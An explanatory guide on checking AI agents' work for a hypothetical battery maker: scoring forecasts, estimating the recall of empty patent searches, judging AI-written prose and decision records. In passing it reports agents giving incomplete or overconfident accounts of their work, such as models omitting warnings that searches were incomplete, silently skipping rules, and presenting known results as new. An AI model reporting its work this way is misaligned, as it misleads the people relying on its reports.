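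Another early test compares the forecast with what better-informed forecasters say later. Suppose the agent says 70% and the company's own analyst says 45%. In July 2028, an independent forecaster who has seen six months of sales says 50%. If that estimate is treated as the outcome, the agent's squared error is 0.04 and the analyst's is 0.0025. If later estimates are well calibrated, this test rewards honest forecasts on average, because the best probability today is also the best prediction of the later estimate. But the later forecaster must not simply repeat the agent's figure, and the test can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

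### Distant and conditional forecasts

These early tests are the only ones available for a question about battery demand in 2050. The criteria may not last that long, since the statistical office may stop publishing the series or change what it counts as a battery. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open question whether AI forecasters' calibration on well-specified questions extends to vaguer, long-range ones. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks for questions that settle in 2028. The checks can reveal incoherent forecasters now, but nobody can tell which forecasters are accurate until the questions settle.

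In a fast-changing field, a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over even to the next year. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss would prove little, because 5% events happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest poor calibration in that field. Some experts disagree that there is a problem, but a battery maker whose market depends on fast-changing technology should still be wary of a record earned elsewhere.

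The company's most important forecasts are conditional, such as whether it will sell 20,000 packs if it enters a country. If it stays out, no later event can show whether 70% was a good answer. Prediction markets refund bets in the same situation. The forecasts that do get scored are a biased sample. If the company enters only countries where the agent forecasts a high chance of success, it will never learn whether the low forecasts were too low.

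AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the models at the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new test.

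The managers want to know what entering would cause, and even a correct conditional forecast may not show this. Suppose the agent says the company's total profit will probably rise if it enters. That may be true only because companies tend to expand when demand is already growing, in which case profit would have risen anyway. The managers could ask for forecasts with and without entry, holding demand, tariffs and other factors the same. Ten factors with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

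The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The battery maker can't replay its decision, but if it stays out of the market and a rival enters with a similar product, the managers could roughly check the agent's forecast against the rival's published sales, provided they had also asked the agent to forecast those sales.

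## How far can an AI's report that nothing was found be trusted?

The company can eventually check the sales forecast against its accounts, but it may never be able to confirm the memo's statement that no patent blocks the product. If the agent missed such a patent, the company may find out only when the owner sues. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they report that no court has ruled on a question, as do scientists when they report that nobody has tried an idea.

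A lawyer can check a patent that the agent found by reading it, but has nothing to check when the agent finds none. How far the managers can trust an empty search depends on its recall, the share of all relevant items that a search finds. If the search would have missed a blocking patent anyway, an empty result is no evidence that none exists.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose the company's patent lawyer thinks, before any search, that there is a 30% chance that a blocking patent exists, and that the agent's search would find it 80% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, a blocking patent would exist in 300. The search would find it in 240 of them and miss it in 60. It would also come up empty in the 700 cases without a blocking patent. So 60 of the 760 empty searches would hide a blocking patent, or about 8%:

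0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.079

| Search that found nothing | Remaining chance of a blocking patent |
|---|---|
| No search yet | 30% |
| One search, 50% recall | 18% |
| One search, 80% recall | 8% |
| One search, 95% recall | 2% |
| Two searches, 80% recall each, independent misses | 1.7% |
| Two searches, 80% recall each, same misses | 8% |

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If its misses are independent of the first search's, it will find the patent in 48 of the 60 remaining cases. If both searches use the same database and keywords, the second may miss it in all 60.

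With the same figures, an independent second search has a 6.3% chance (48 in 760) of finding a blocking patent after the first search finds nothing. If finding it before launch would save the company €10 million, the second search is worth up to about €630,000, but it is worth nothing if it misses everything the first one missed.

The lawyer's starting estimate matters too. If a search with 80% recall finds nothing, a starting estimate of 10% instead of 30% falls to about 2%, and an estimate of 60% falls to 23%.

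### How much do AI agents find?

The closest test to the battery maker's search is *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from PatSnap, which sells patent search software. It used 60 cases in which a court had found that a product infringed one or more patents. It gave agents the product's technical features and the country, and asked for patents that might block the product. The best agents found every infringed patent and marked it as high risk in 55% of the cases. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average recall, finding and marking 72.5% of the infringed patents. With that recall, an empty search would lower a 30% chance that a blocking patent exists to about 11%.

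That figure is only a rough guide. Stronger models have come out since, but the test covers only patents that went to court, and it does not penalize agents for marking harmless patents as high risk. Results also depended heavily on the harness, the program that manages a model's steps and tool calls. Kimi K3 passed 3.3% of the cases in one harness and 53.3% in another, so the managers need a recall figure for the whole system they use, not just for its model.

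Some agents found the right patent and then dismissed it. In one harness, GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.3% of the infringed patents on average but marked only 47.4% as high risk. An agent can therefore report no blocking patent even though one was in its results. The agents did far worse on design patents, which protect a product's appearance. Only one combination of model and harness passed any of the 80 cases, and it passed one.

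In *Novel or Not?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured at which stage AI agents lose relevant documents. The agents assessed 1,000 US patent applications by searching about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers for prior art (earlier publications that show an invention is not new). On average, Opus 5's search results included 48.7% of the documents the official examiner cited. It opened 35.6% of the cited documents and used 32.4% in its assessment. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, used only 19.5% but reached the same decision as the examiner on 87.6% of applications, the highest rate of any model. An agent can reach the right verdict after a poor search, so a good record of verdicts is weak evidence that it finds most of the relevant documents.

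One reason for low recall is that agents don't read everything. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document that met a condition, such as every paper reporting a certain drug reaction, in ten collections of 4,600 to 291,000 documents. GPT-6.1 Sol found 62.8% of the relevant documents, GPT-6 Astra 69.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 81.9%. When they had just 100 documents to sort, all three made few mistakes, so they would have recognised most of the documents they missed if they had read them.

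The two OpenAI models mostly searched for text patterns instead of reading. Their recall was 80% and 84% on a tenth of each collection, but fell to 48% and 53% as the collections grew. Their answers rarely included a warning that the results might be incomplete, even when the models had reviewed less than half of the documents. Opus 5.5 split the reading among sub-agents, which cost far more. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, reached 80.8% recall at lower cost than Opus 5.5 because a program made it classify every document. The battery maker could do the same by narrowing the search to a few thousand patents in the right technical classes and having a cheap model read them all.

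Searches of the research literature score lower still. In *TaxoBench* (2026), three recent agents found at most 25.1% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Part of the shortfall comes from using experts' reference lists as the standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that these lists are incomplete and include papers that are not about the topic. In the same paper, an AI system that read a paper's full text and followed its references had about ten times the recall of a plain keyword search.

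In the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)'s *Automated Search Pilot Program*, an AI system searches for prior art before an examiner takes up the application. According to Borella (2026), the applicant receives up to ten documents ranked by relevance and a search string they can run themselves. Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (2026) reports that the office extended the pilot to 1 June 2026 and doubled its target to 3,200 applications. The office wanted more information about how well the search works. The list is useful because applicants can open each document, but it isn't evidence that no other relevant prior art exists.

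### Estimating the recall of a particular search

Benchmarks don't measure the recall of the battery maker's own search, but the managers can estimate it by checking whether the agent finds patents they already know about. Since they can't add fake patents to an official register, their lawyer can list 25 real ones on similar batteries and have the agent search the field without seeing the list. If the agent finds 20, its recall is about 80%, though with so few patents anything from 61% to 91% is plausible. If a search for blocking patents then found nothing, there would still be a 4% to 14% chance that one exists.

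Known items may be easier to find than unknown ones, since somebody has already found them. They also stop being a fair test once someone uses them to improve the search. This happened in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. Its first search found 22 of 32 known studies, or 69%. After the reviewers revised their search terms, it found 30, or 94%, but some of the new terms came from the studies it had missed. The reviewers acknowledged this and also looked through the titles published in 21 journals and conferences. They found 16 relevant papers that the search had missed and 55 that it had found, which suggests that the search finds only 77.5% of relevant papers.

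In legal discovery, each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers can check for any they missed with an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents that matched no search term or that they had judged irrelevant, as Sidley explains. Courts can require the test. In January 2023, a court ordered the company Deal Genius to run one on its emails in a patent dispute over cooling fans worn around the neck, according to the decision published by FindLaw.

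If a share p of the discarded documents is relevant, a random sample of n of them contains no relevant ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers find no relevant documents in the sample, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For a sample of 300, that limit is about 1%.

Even a low rate of missed documents can leave many relevant ones in a large discard pile. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, rechecked 50 discarded records and found no eligible study. By the rule of three, the rate is below 6%, but 6% of a pile of 4,000 would be 240 studies, so the review warns that its recheck does not establish perfect recall. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example with a larger sample,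 in which reviewers read 1,078 documents from a discard pile of 100,000 and find 3 relevant ones. The pile then probably contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents, so a search that had found 4,000 relevant documents would have a recall of 83% to 99%.

An elusion test is therefore poorly suited to finding a single blocking patent. If the blocking patent is among 10,000 discarded ones, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and the lawyer would have to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance. The sample can still show that the search was badly designed. If several of the 300 concern the company's own battery chemistry, the search was too narrow.

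The test also covers only the pile that the reviewers sample. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 rejected papers and found that 7 belonged in the review. From this, the reviewers estimated that they had kept 98.6% of the eligible papers their searches returned. They point out that the figure doesn't cover papers the searches missed.

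Capture and recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals, can estimate some of what no search returned. Suppose one search finds 20 patents on the company's battery chemistry and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search found half of the first one's patents, so its recall is probably about 50%, and its 15 patents are about half of all that exist. The general formula, which *No one data source captures all* used to count maternal deaths in Indonesia, multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap:

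20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The searches found 25 different patents between them, so about five are still missing.

This assumes that the two searches miss things independently. Suppose another 30 patents exist only in Korean, which neither search covers. The overlap stays the same and the estimate is still 30, but the true number is 60. When searches tend to miss the same things, the estimate is too low and the searches look more complete than they are. Statisticians can model this tendency when there are more than two searches, but the estimate varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a medical review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

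Even when several reviewers agree, they may all have made the same mistake. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 records. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and on a second look the researchers decided that 2 of those 13 should have been read in full.

Capture and recapture fails when both searches find nothing, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A corrected version, Chapman's formula, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many infections went unreported. Chapman's formula gives (1 × 1 / 1) − 1 = 0 for two empty searches, however bad the searches were.

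The managers can avoid this problem by having both searches collect every patent on the battery chemistry, whether or not it blocks the product. With the numbers above, the two searches together would have found about 25 of 30, or 83%. If none of the 25 blocks the product, the chance of a blocking patent falls from 30% to about 7%. This assumes that blocking patents are as easy to find as the others, which may not be true if they use broader or more unusual wording.

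### What should a search log contain?

None of these estimates is possible unless the managers know what the agent searched. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how models reason about missing information, accepts a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. The memo's statement that "no blocking patent was found" doesn't mention a scope at all. A log that supplies one could look like this:

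| Entry | Example for the battery maker |
|---|---|
| Question | Patents in force in the new country that cover the cells, casing or charger |
| Sources and dates | The national patent register, searched on 2 December 2026, complete to 20 November |
| Queries | Every query and filter, word for word, including those that returned nothing |
| Result of each query | 412 matches, all retrieved; or no match; or the database did not respond |
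| Documents | The 61 patents opened, with a reason for rejecting each |
| Gaps | Documents in Korean; applications not yet published |
| Recall | Found 20 of 25 known patents |

The log has to distinguish a query that matched nothing from one that failed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, warns against treating a failed lookup as a "no", for example by reporting no outage when the monitoring data is unreachable. Shortened results cause a similar problem. An agent that sees only the first 20 matches can't say what the rest contain, so *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) limits any claim of absence to the material the agent checked.

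Listing the gaps shows the managers which risks a better search could reduce. They can pay for a search in Korean, but no search will find an application that a rival filed last month, because patent offices generally publish applications only 18 months after filing.

The search software, rather than the agent, should record the log. In *PARIS* (2026), an AI system for reviewing research literature, agents sometimes silently skipped rules that existed only as written instructions, and the numbers they wrote were the least reliable part of the output.

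The lawyer can also list the databases and patent classes the search must cover before it begins, then compare that list with the log afterward. *GroundEval* (2026) tests agents this way. One of its questions is whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. To pass, the agent must correctly answer "no" and must also have looked in the places where such a report would be.

Someone other than the agent should interpret the log, since agents can misread an unsuccessful search. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from a collection and let models search the rest. Every model did worse than when it answered from memory, apparently because the irrelevant results led models to give up correct answers they would otherwise have given.

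### When "nothing found" becomes "this is new"

A claim that an idea is new also rests on a search that found nothing. In autumn 2025, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed as open 685 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that, in practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and had not found one. Nobody knew how often those searches missed a solution that had been published. With GPT-5's help, they found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

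On 12 October, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI accurately described one of these finds as a problem solved 20 years earlier. But after Sellke reported all ten, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. He later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The ridicule that followed obscured GPT-5's real success in finding papers that mathematicians had missed. Anyone could confirm that success by opening the papers, but Weil had mistakenly treated an "open" listing as proof that no solution existed.

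AI systems have since solved Erdős problems, but it can take time to learn which solutions are new. A July 2026 survey, *From Solvers to Research*, counts 57 problems that AI solved with little human help and for which nobody has found a comparable earlier result. For another 24, somebody later found comparable work in the literature. So about 30% of the 81 solutions that had no known precedent when they appeared turned out to have one. The count of 57 could still fall, because it also depends on searches that found nothing. An old solution may also have been in a model's training data, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution already existed.

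AI research agents make the same mistake about their own work. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research in machine-learning theory, reports that among the most common failures of automated research is confidently presenting established results as new. Keyword searches are a weak defence because models can describe a known method in new terms, as *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports from earlier work. An agent can also mistake its own poor search for a gap in the field. In one *PARIS* review of AI tools for literature reviews, none of the papers covered removing duplicate records. Tools for this do exist, and the developers traced the apparent gap to the system's search queries.

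Many research agents include a novelty check, but these vary widely in quality. For *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 95 published papers as 380 proposals that looked new. They then gave each check a proposal and a list of up to 20 earlier papers that included the original. One check rejected all 380 proposals, but it still rejected 359 of them after the researchers took the original off the list. Another never rejected anything. The researchers' own check, ClaimNov, which compares a proposal with earlier work claim by claim, rejected 367 proposals with the original on the list and only 18 without it.

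In ClaimNov, the check only had to recognise the original among 20 papers, but a real search would first have to find that paper among millions. If the search retrieved the original half the time, a check that recognised 97% of the originals it was shown would catch about 48% of copies.

The *pAI/MSc* system starts its literature search by assuming that its main claim is already known, then looks for proof that it is. The battery maker could similarly ask a second agent to build the strongest case that some patent blocks the product, using different databases and search terms from the first agent's. This agent will probably flag more harmless patents, but the lawyer can check and dismiss them, and an hour of the lawyer's time costs much less than a patent lawsuit after launch.

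## How can the quality of AI-written prose be judged when experts disagree?

A blocking patent either exists or it doesn't, whoever does the looking. The memo's prose has no answer of that kind.

The managers can still count the text's words, look up its figures and confirm that every required section is there. They should do this separately from judging the style, because an editor who has just found a wrong figure may think less of the style too. It takes judgment to decide whether the memo is clear, whether it has a voice of its own, and whether a busy director will want to finish it, and people agree much less about such things. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects published figures on agreement. In one study, five people verifying factual claims reached a kappa of 0.68. In another, seven people rating the quality of arguments reached at most 0.22 on a similar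 measure.

### What agreement figures mean

The formula for kappa, the measure used above for rubric graders, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors each approve 70% of texts and give the same verdict on 80%. If they approved texts at random at that rate, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

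Two editors who share no standard can also agree on 80% of texts. If each rejects 10% and they never reject the same text, they disagree on only 20%. At those rejection rates, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so theirs is slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.11). A percentage of agreement therefore means little without the approval rates.

Low agreement also weakens any claim that one text is better than another. Suppose 70% of experts would prefer version A of the memo to version B. Two experts picked at random will then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found the same rate among experts who compared AI-written research reports. With a 70–30 split, a single expert has a 70% chance of picking the version most experts prefer. A panel's majority vote has a 78% chance with three experts, 84% with five, and 90% with nine. Even when the majority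 view is certain, three experts in ten still prefer the other version.

### Why compare texts instead of scoring them?

Scores add another source of disagreement, because people use scales differently. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 trained writers rated AI-written paragraphs from 1 to 10. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. These two mostly rated different paragraphs, but from the same pool, so the gap probably reflects how strictly they marked more than differences in the prose. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting each writer's scores to the same average and spread. A delegator with one score from each of two editors can't make that adjustment, but can ask both which of two versions is better, since a strict editor and a lenient one can easily agree on that.

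Statisticians can turn many such choices into a scale. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each text a strength and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. A should then beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. *UI-Bench* (2025), a test of AI design tools, cites earlier projects in which rankings from repeated comparisons had a reliability of about 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. That figure describes a ranking built from many choices and doesn't measure how far to trust one editor's choice between two memos.

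People rating image captions also agreed more when they compared captions than when they scored them, according to *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026). But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparison amplifies small differences in tone or style when the judge is an AI system. An editor who must choose between two nearly identical paragraphs may also base the choice on a single word, so it helps to ask how strong the preference is.

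### What trained readers think of AI prose

Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, has led several of the main studies. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty and colleagues asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they judge creativity in a story, and condensed the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned. Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest with the same plots and at similar lengths. The magazine's stories passed 85% of the tests, and the three models' stories passed between 9% and 30%.

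Those models are long out of date, but the pattern of agreement is still informative. The experts' kappa averaged only 0.41 on individual tests, but their correlation was 0.69 on the number of tests a story passed. Adding up 14 verdicts cancels some of the noise in each one. The choice of stories must also have raised the correlation, since most trained readers would rank the magazine's fiction above GPT-3.5's.

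*Can AI writing be salvaged?* similarly found that editors can agree that a passage needs work while disagreeing about what is wrong with it. In the study, 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, most often to fix awkward wording, poor sentence structure, needless explanation and clichés. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they marked overlapped moderately (0.57, where 1 is complete overlap), but the figure fell to 0.23 when their reasons also had to match. For example, one writer marked the phrase "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" as a cliché and another marked it as redundant, and both criticisms were reasonable. Yet when 12 writers ranked three versions of each paragraph blind, they tended to prefer the human-edited version, which had an average rank of about 1.5, compared with 2.0 for an AI-edited version and 2.5 for the original.

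Experts and ordinary readers can disagree more sharply. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better-written excerpt from each pair without knowing which one a human had written. The writers never judged their own work.

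When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which covers the same writing task, reports that experts chose the human text 82.7% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and both groups preferred the AI's new excerpts. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the earlier excerpts but only 3% of the new ones, which also contained fewer clichés. The experts therefore seem to have objected largely to recognisable habits of AI prose in the earlier excerpts.

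The table gives the results for writing quality.

| Readers | Kappa before fine-tuning | Kappa after fine-tuning | Chance of choosing the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 0.41 | 0.67 | 58% |
| 516 general readers | 0.08 | 0.12 | 70% |

The trained writers mostly agreed, pair by pair, on which excerpt was better (their kappa was 0.67). Their overall preference was close to even, at 58%, because the AI won some pairs and lost others. The general readers had a stronger overall preference but hardly agreed on particular pairs. If every reader picked the AI text 70% of the time at random, the group would clearly favour AI and its kappa would be zero. A group's overall preference for AI text can therefore be a poor guide to what any one reader will think of any one text.

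More recent models have narrowed the gap without specialised training. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers compared published English translations of 15 new novels with translations by agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading about 30 pages of each version, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%), which could be luck. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%), which is statistically significant. The shares are similar, so the two results differ mainly in the amount of evidence. The AI's quality also varied more within a book, so a good opening page is weak evidence about later pages.

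These readers correctly identified the AI's version only 17 times out of 30, and they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found in an experiment with 556 people that labelling a passage as human-written raised readers' preference for it by 13.7 percentage points. The battery maker's editor should therefore judge the drafts without knowing which one came from the agent.

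### Can another AI judge the prose?

An AI judge can compare hundreds of drafts in the time an editor needs for one, but how well AI judges agree with human ones varies greatly between studies. In *Art or Artifice?*, the models agreed with the majority of experts about as often as expected by chance (kappa was about zero). In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) assembled 4,729 comparisons of writing, most of them by experts. GPT-4o picked the preferred text 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The newer o3 reached 64%, and a small model that the researchers trained on writers' edits reached 74%. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used Reddit stories judged by ordinary users. The best general model agreed with the users 73% of the time, and specially trained models 78%.

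Some of this success may come from easy cues. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) paired texts of similar length with no errors of grammar or fact, and the accuracy of general models used as judges fell to 53.9%. Length is one such cue. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), AI judges chose the longer of two summaries about 74% of the time, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. A longer summary may contain more information, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding and completeness separately. Gemini and Llama models favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly disfavoured them. All the judges could usually tell a complete answer from one that had been cut short.

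AI judges also tend to favour polished AI prose. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 AI stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. People rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The AI judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its scores could not separate a good AI story from a dull one. When it rated how surprising the human stories were, its ratings had almost no correlation with people's (0.01).

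AI judges seem to prefer their own writing more because of its style than because it is theirs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements, which have no prose style, and their preference for their own work disappeared. It returned when the researchers labelled a set as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

*The Alien Space of Science* provides the best evidence for AI judges. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. If experts split 70–30, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match only 70% of them, so 68% is close to the maximum. However, the test used only ten pairs of reports, and AI wrote both reports in each pair, so a preference for AI style would not have affected the result. On workplace-style outreach messages,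 *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found a correlation of 0.28 between human raters, but only 0.17 between the AI judge and the average of three raters. The AI judge did poorly, since an average is less noisy than one person's rating and should be easier to match.

The battery maker could still use an AI judge to sort many drafts. It should compare drafts of equal length, show each pair in both orders, and use a judge from a different developer than the agent's. These steps would not make the judge's taste match the directors'.

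### Is disagreement noise or a difference in taste?

Disagreement can be understood as measurement error. On this view, each reader misjudges a text's real quality slightly, because they are tired, in a hurry or distracted by one bad sentence, and averaging many readers' judgments gives a more accurate estimate. Psychologists who study creativity often work this way, and define a product as creative to the extent that experts independently agree that it is. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study that found extremely high agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. In *RAVEL* (2026), raters trained in writing reached a kappa of 0.71 on AI texts.

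People's own inconsistency supports this view. The researchers who rated the same idea twice for Zhang, Wang and Chen's study often gave it noticeably different scores, which differences in expertise can't explain. Disagreement is also greatest when texts are close in quality. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* found that when its trained model scored two texts within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. The figure was 80% when the scores were more than three points apart.

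If disagreement is noise, the remedy is to add raters, average their verdicts and have them discuss the cases where they differ. Discussion helps when one rater has missed something that another can point out, but it doesn't guarantee a shared standard. *TASTE*'s raters discussed their disagreements, and other researchers still matched its labels only about 77% of the time. Training raters can also produce agreement by teaching them all the same taste. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a writing test whose 11 professional raters spent eight hours learning a common rubric. The test then dropped every pair on which fewer than two of three raters agreed, which removed the cases that would have shown how much they differed.

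The other view is that readers want different things, so an average of their preferences describes none of them. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the preferences of 101 readers across 1,471 stories and found two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, cared about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion. But the lay readers and the experts came from different studies and read different stories, so the split may partly reflect differences between the stories.

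The comparison of trained writers with general readers doesn't have that flaw, because both groups judged excerpts from the same contest. Before fine-tuning, the two groups tended to have opposite preferences. Random error could weaken a group's preference but wouldn't reverse it. Weighting all 544 readers equally would give general readers 95% of the weight and hide the experts' strong dislike of the AI prose. Experts also differ among themselves. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who graded long research answers on the same criteria weighed those criteria differently when choosing the best answer.

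When tastes differ, a group may have no favourite. Suppose one director ranks three drafts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Hiring more editors with the same tastes will not resolve this. Managers have to decide whose opinion matters and for what purpose, and then report how opinions were divided, for example "Two of the three directors preferred the short version, and the third wanted the reasoning in full."

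Even a single reader needs a stated purpose to judge the prose against. The University of Michigan's interview about the imitation study, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), gives the example of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. The AI could write fluent prose that some lay readers might rate highly, but it struggled to sound like him. Whether it did well depends on whether the client wanted good prose or an imitation of his style.

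Both views are partly right, and the managers can find out which matters more for their own readers by showing each reader a few of the same pairs again a week later, in the opposite order. A reader who often reverses their choices is inconsistent, and more readings will help. If two readers each repeat their choices but keep disagreeing with each other, they have different tastes, and averaging their choices will hide the difference.

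### What can one editor learn in an hour?

Most people who delegate work to AI don't have nine experts or a spare week. The writers in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* took about three hours to edit 25 paragraphs averaging 205 words, so an hour is enough for about eight. The managers should choose the paragraphs that every director will read, such as the summary and the recommendation. They should also tell the editor that the directors know batteries but not the new country, and will vote after one reading.

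The editor can begin by reading the summary once, putting it away and writing down what the memo recommends, why, and what would change the recommendation. This gives the managers a way to check part of what "clarity" means. If an attentive professional gets the recommendation wrong, some directors probably will too. The editor can then mark each sentence that needed a second reading and say why. The managers can check problems such as a pronoun that could refer to either of two companies, even if they don't share the editor's taste.

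If the agent has written two versions, the editor can instead compare them paragraph by paragraph, without knowing which is newer. An editor with no real preference would choose the newer version in at least seven of eight pairs only 3.5% of the time. That result is good evidence that this editor prefers the newer version, but the directors may not. The managers would learn more about the directors' view from ten minutes with one director, who reads the summary and explains it back, than from a second editor's score.

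## Does it help to see the rejected alternatives and competing hypotheses?

A director can understand a clearly written recommendation without knowing what the company would give up by following it. The managers can therefore ask the agent for a decision record, which lists the options it considered, the evidence for and against each, why it dropped the ones it did, and what would reverse its choice. Suppose the agent recommends entering the new country and rejects licensing the battery design to a local manufacturer. Its entry for the rejected option could be bad or good:

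| Part | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Option | A more cautious approach | License the design to a local manufacturer |
| For | Lower risk | A royalty of €50 a pack and no fixed costs |
| Against | Limited upside | At 20,000 packs a year, it earns €1.0 million, against €1.6 million from entering |
| Why rejected | Entering is the stronger choice | It earns less at the forecast level of sales |
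| What would reverse the choice | A major change in the market | Expected sales below 16,000 packs a year |

The managers can check the good entry, whereas the bad one would suit almost any product in any country. Suppose entering earns €200 a pack, €150 more than the licence, before fixed costs of €2.4 million a year. If the licensee would sell as many packs as the company, the two options earn the same at 2,400,000 / 150 = 16,000 packs a year. The choice now depends largely on the sales forecast, which the company can at least compare with actual sales later.

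### Heuer's method

Intelligence analysts have long used a formal version of this practice, the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer of the CIA published in 1999. He had noticed that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. But much of that evidence may fit other answers just as well. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can learn little from it about which illness the patient has. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps tell the hypotheses apart.

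Suppose the agent's main argument for entering is that rivals shipped 40% more packs to the country last year. Heuer's eight steps would test what that increase means:

1. List the possible explanations, ideally with people from different backgrounds. Here they are lasting demand, a temporary subsidy, and distributors building up stock.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but is missing.
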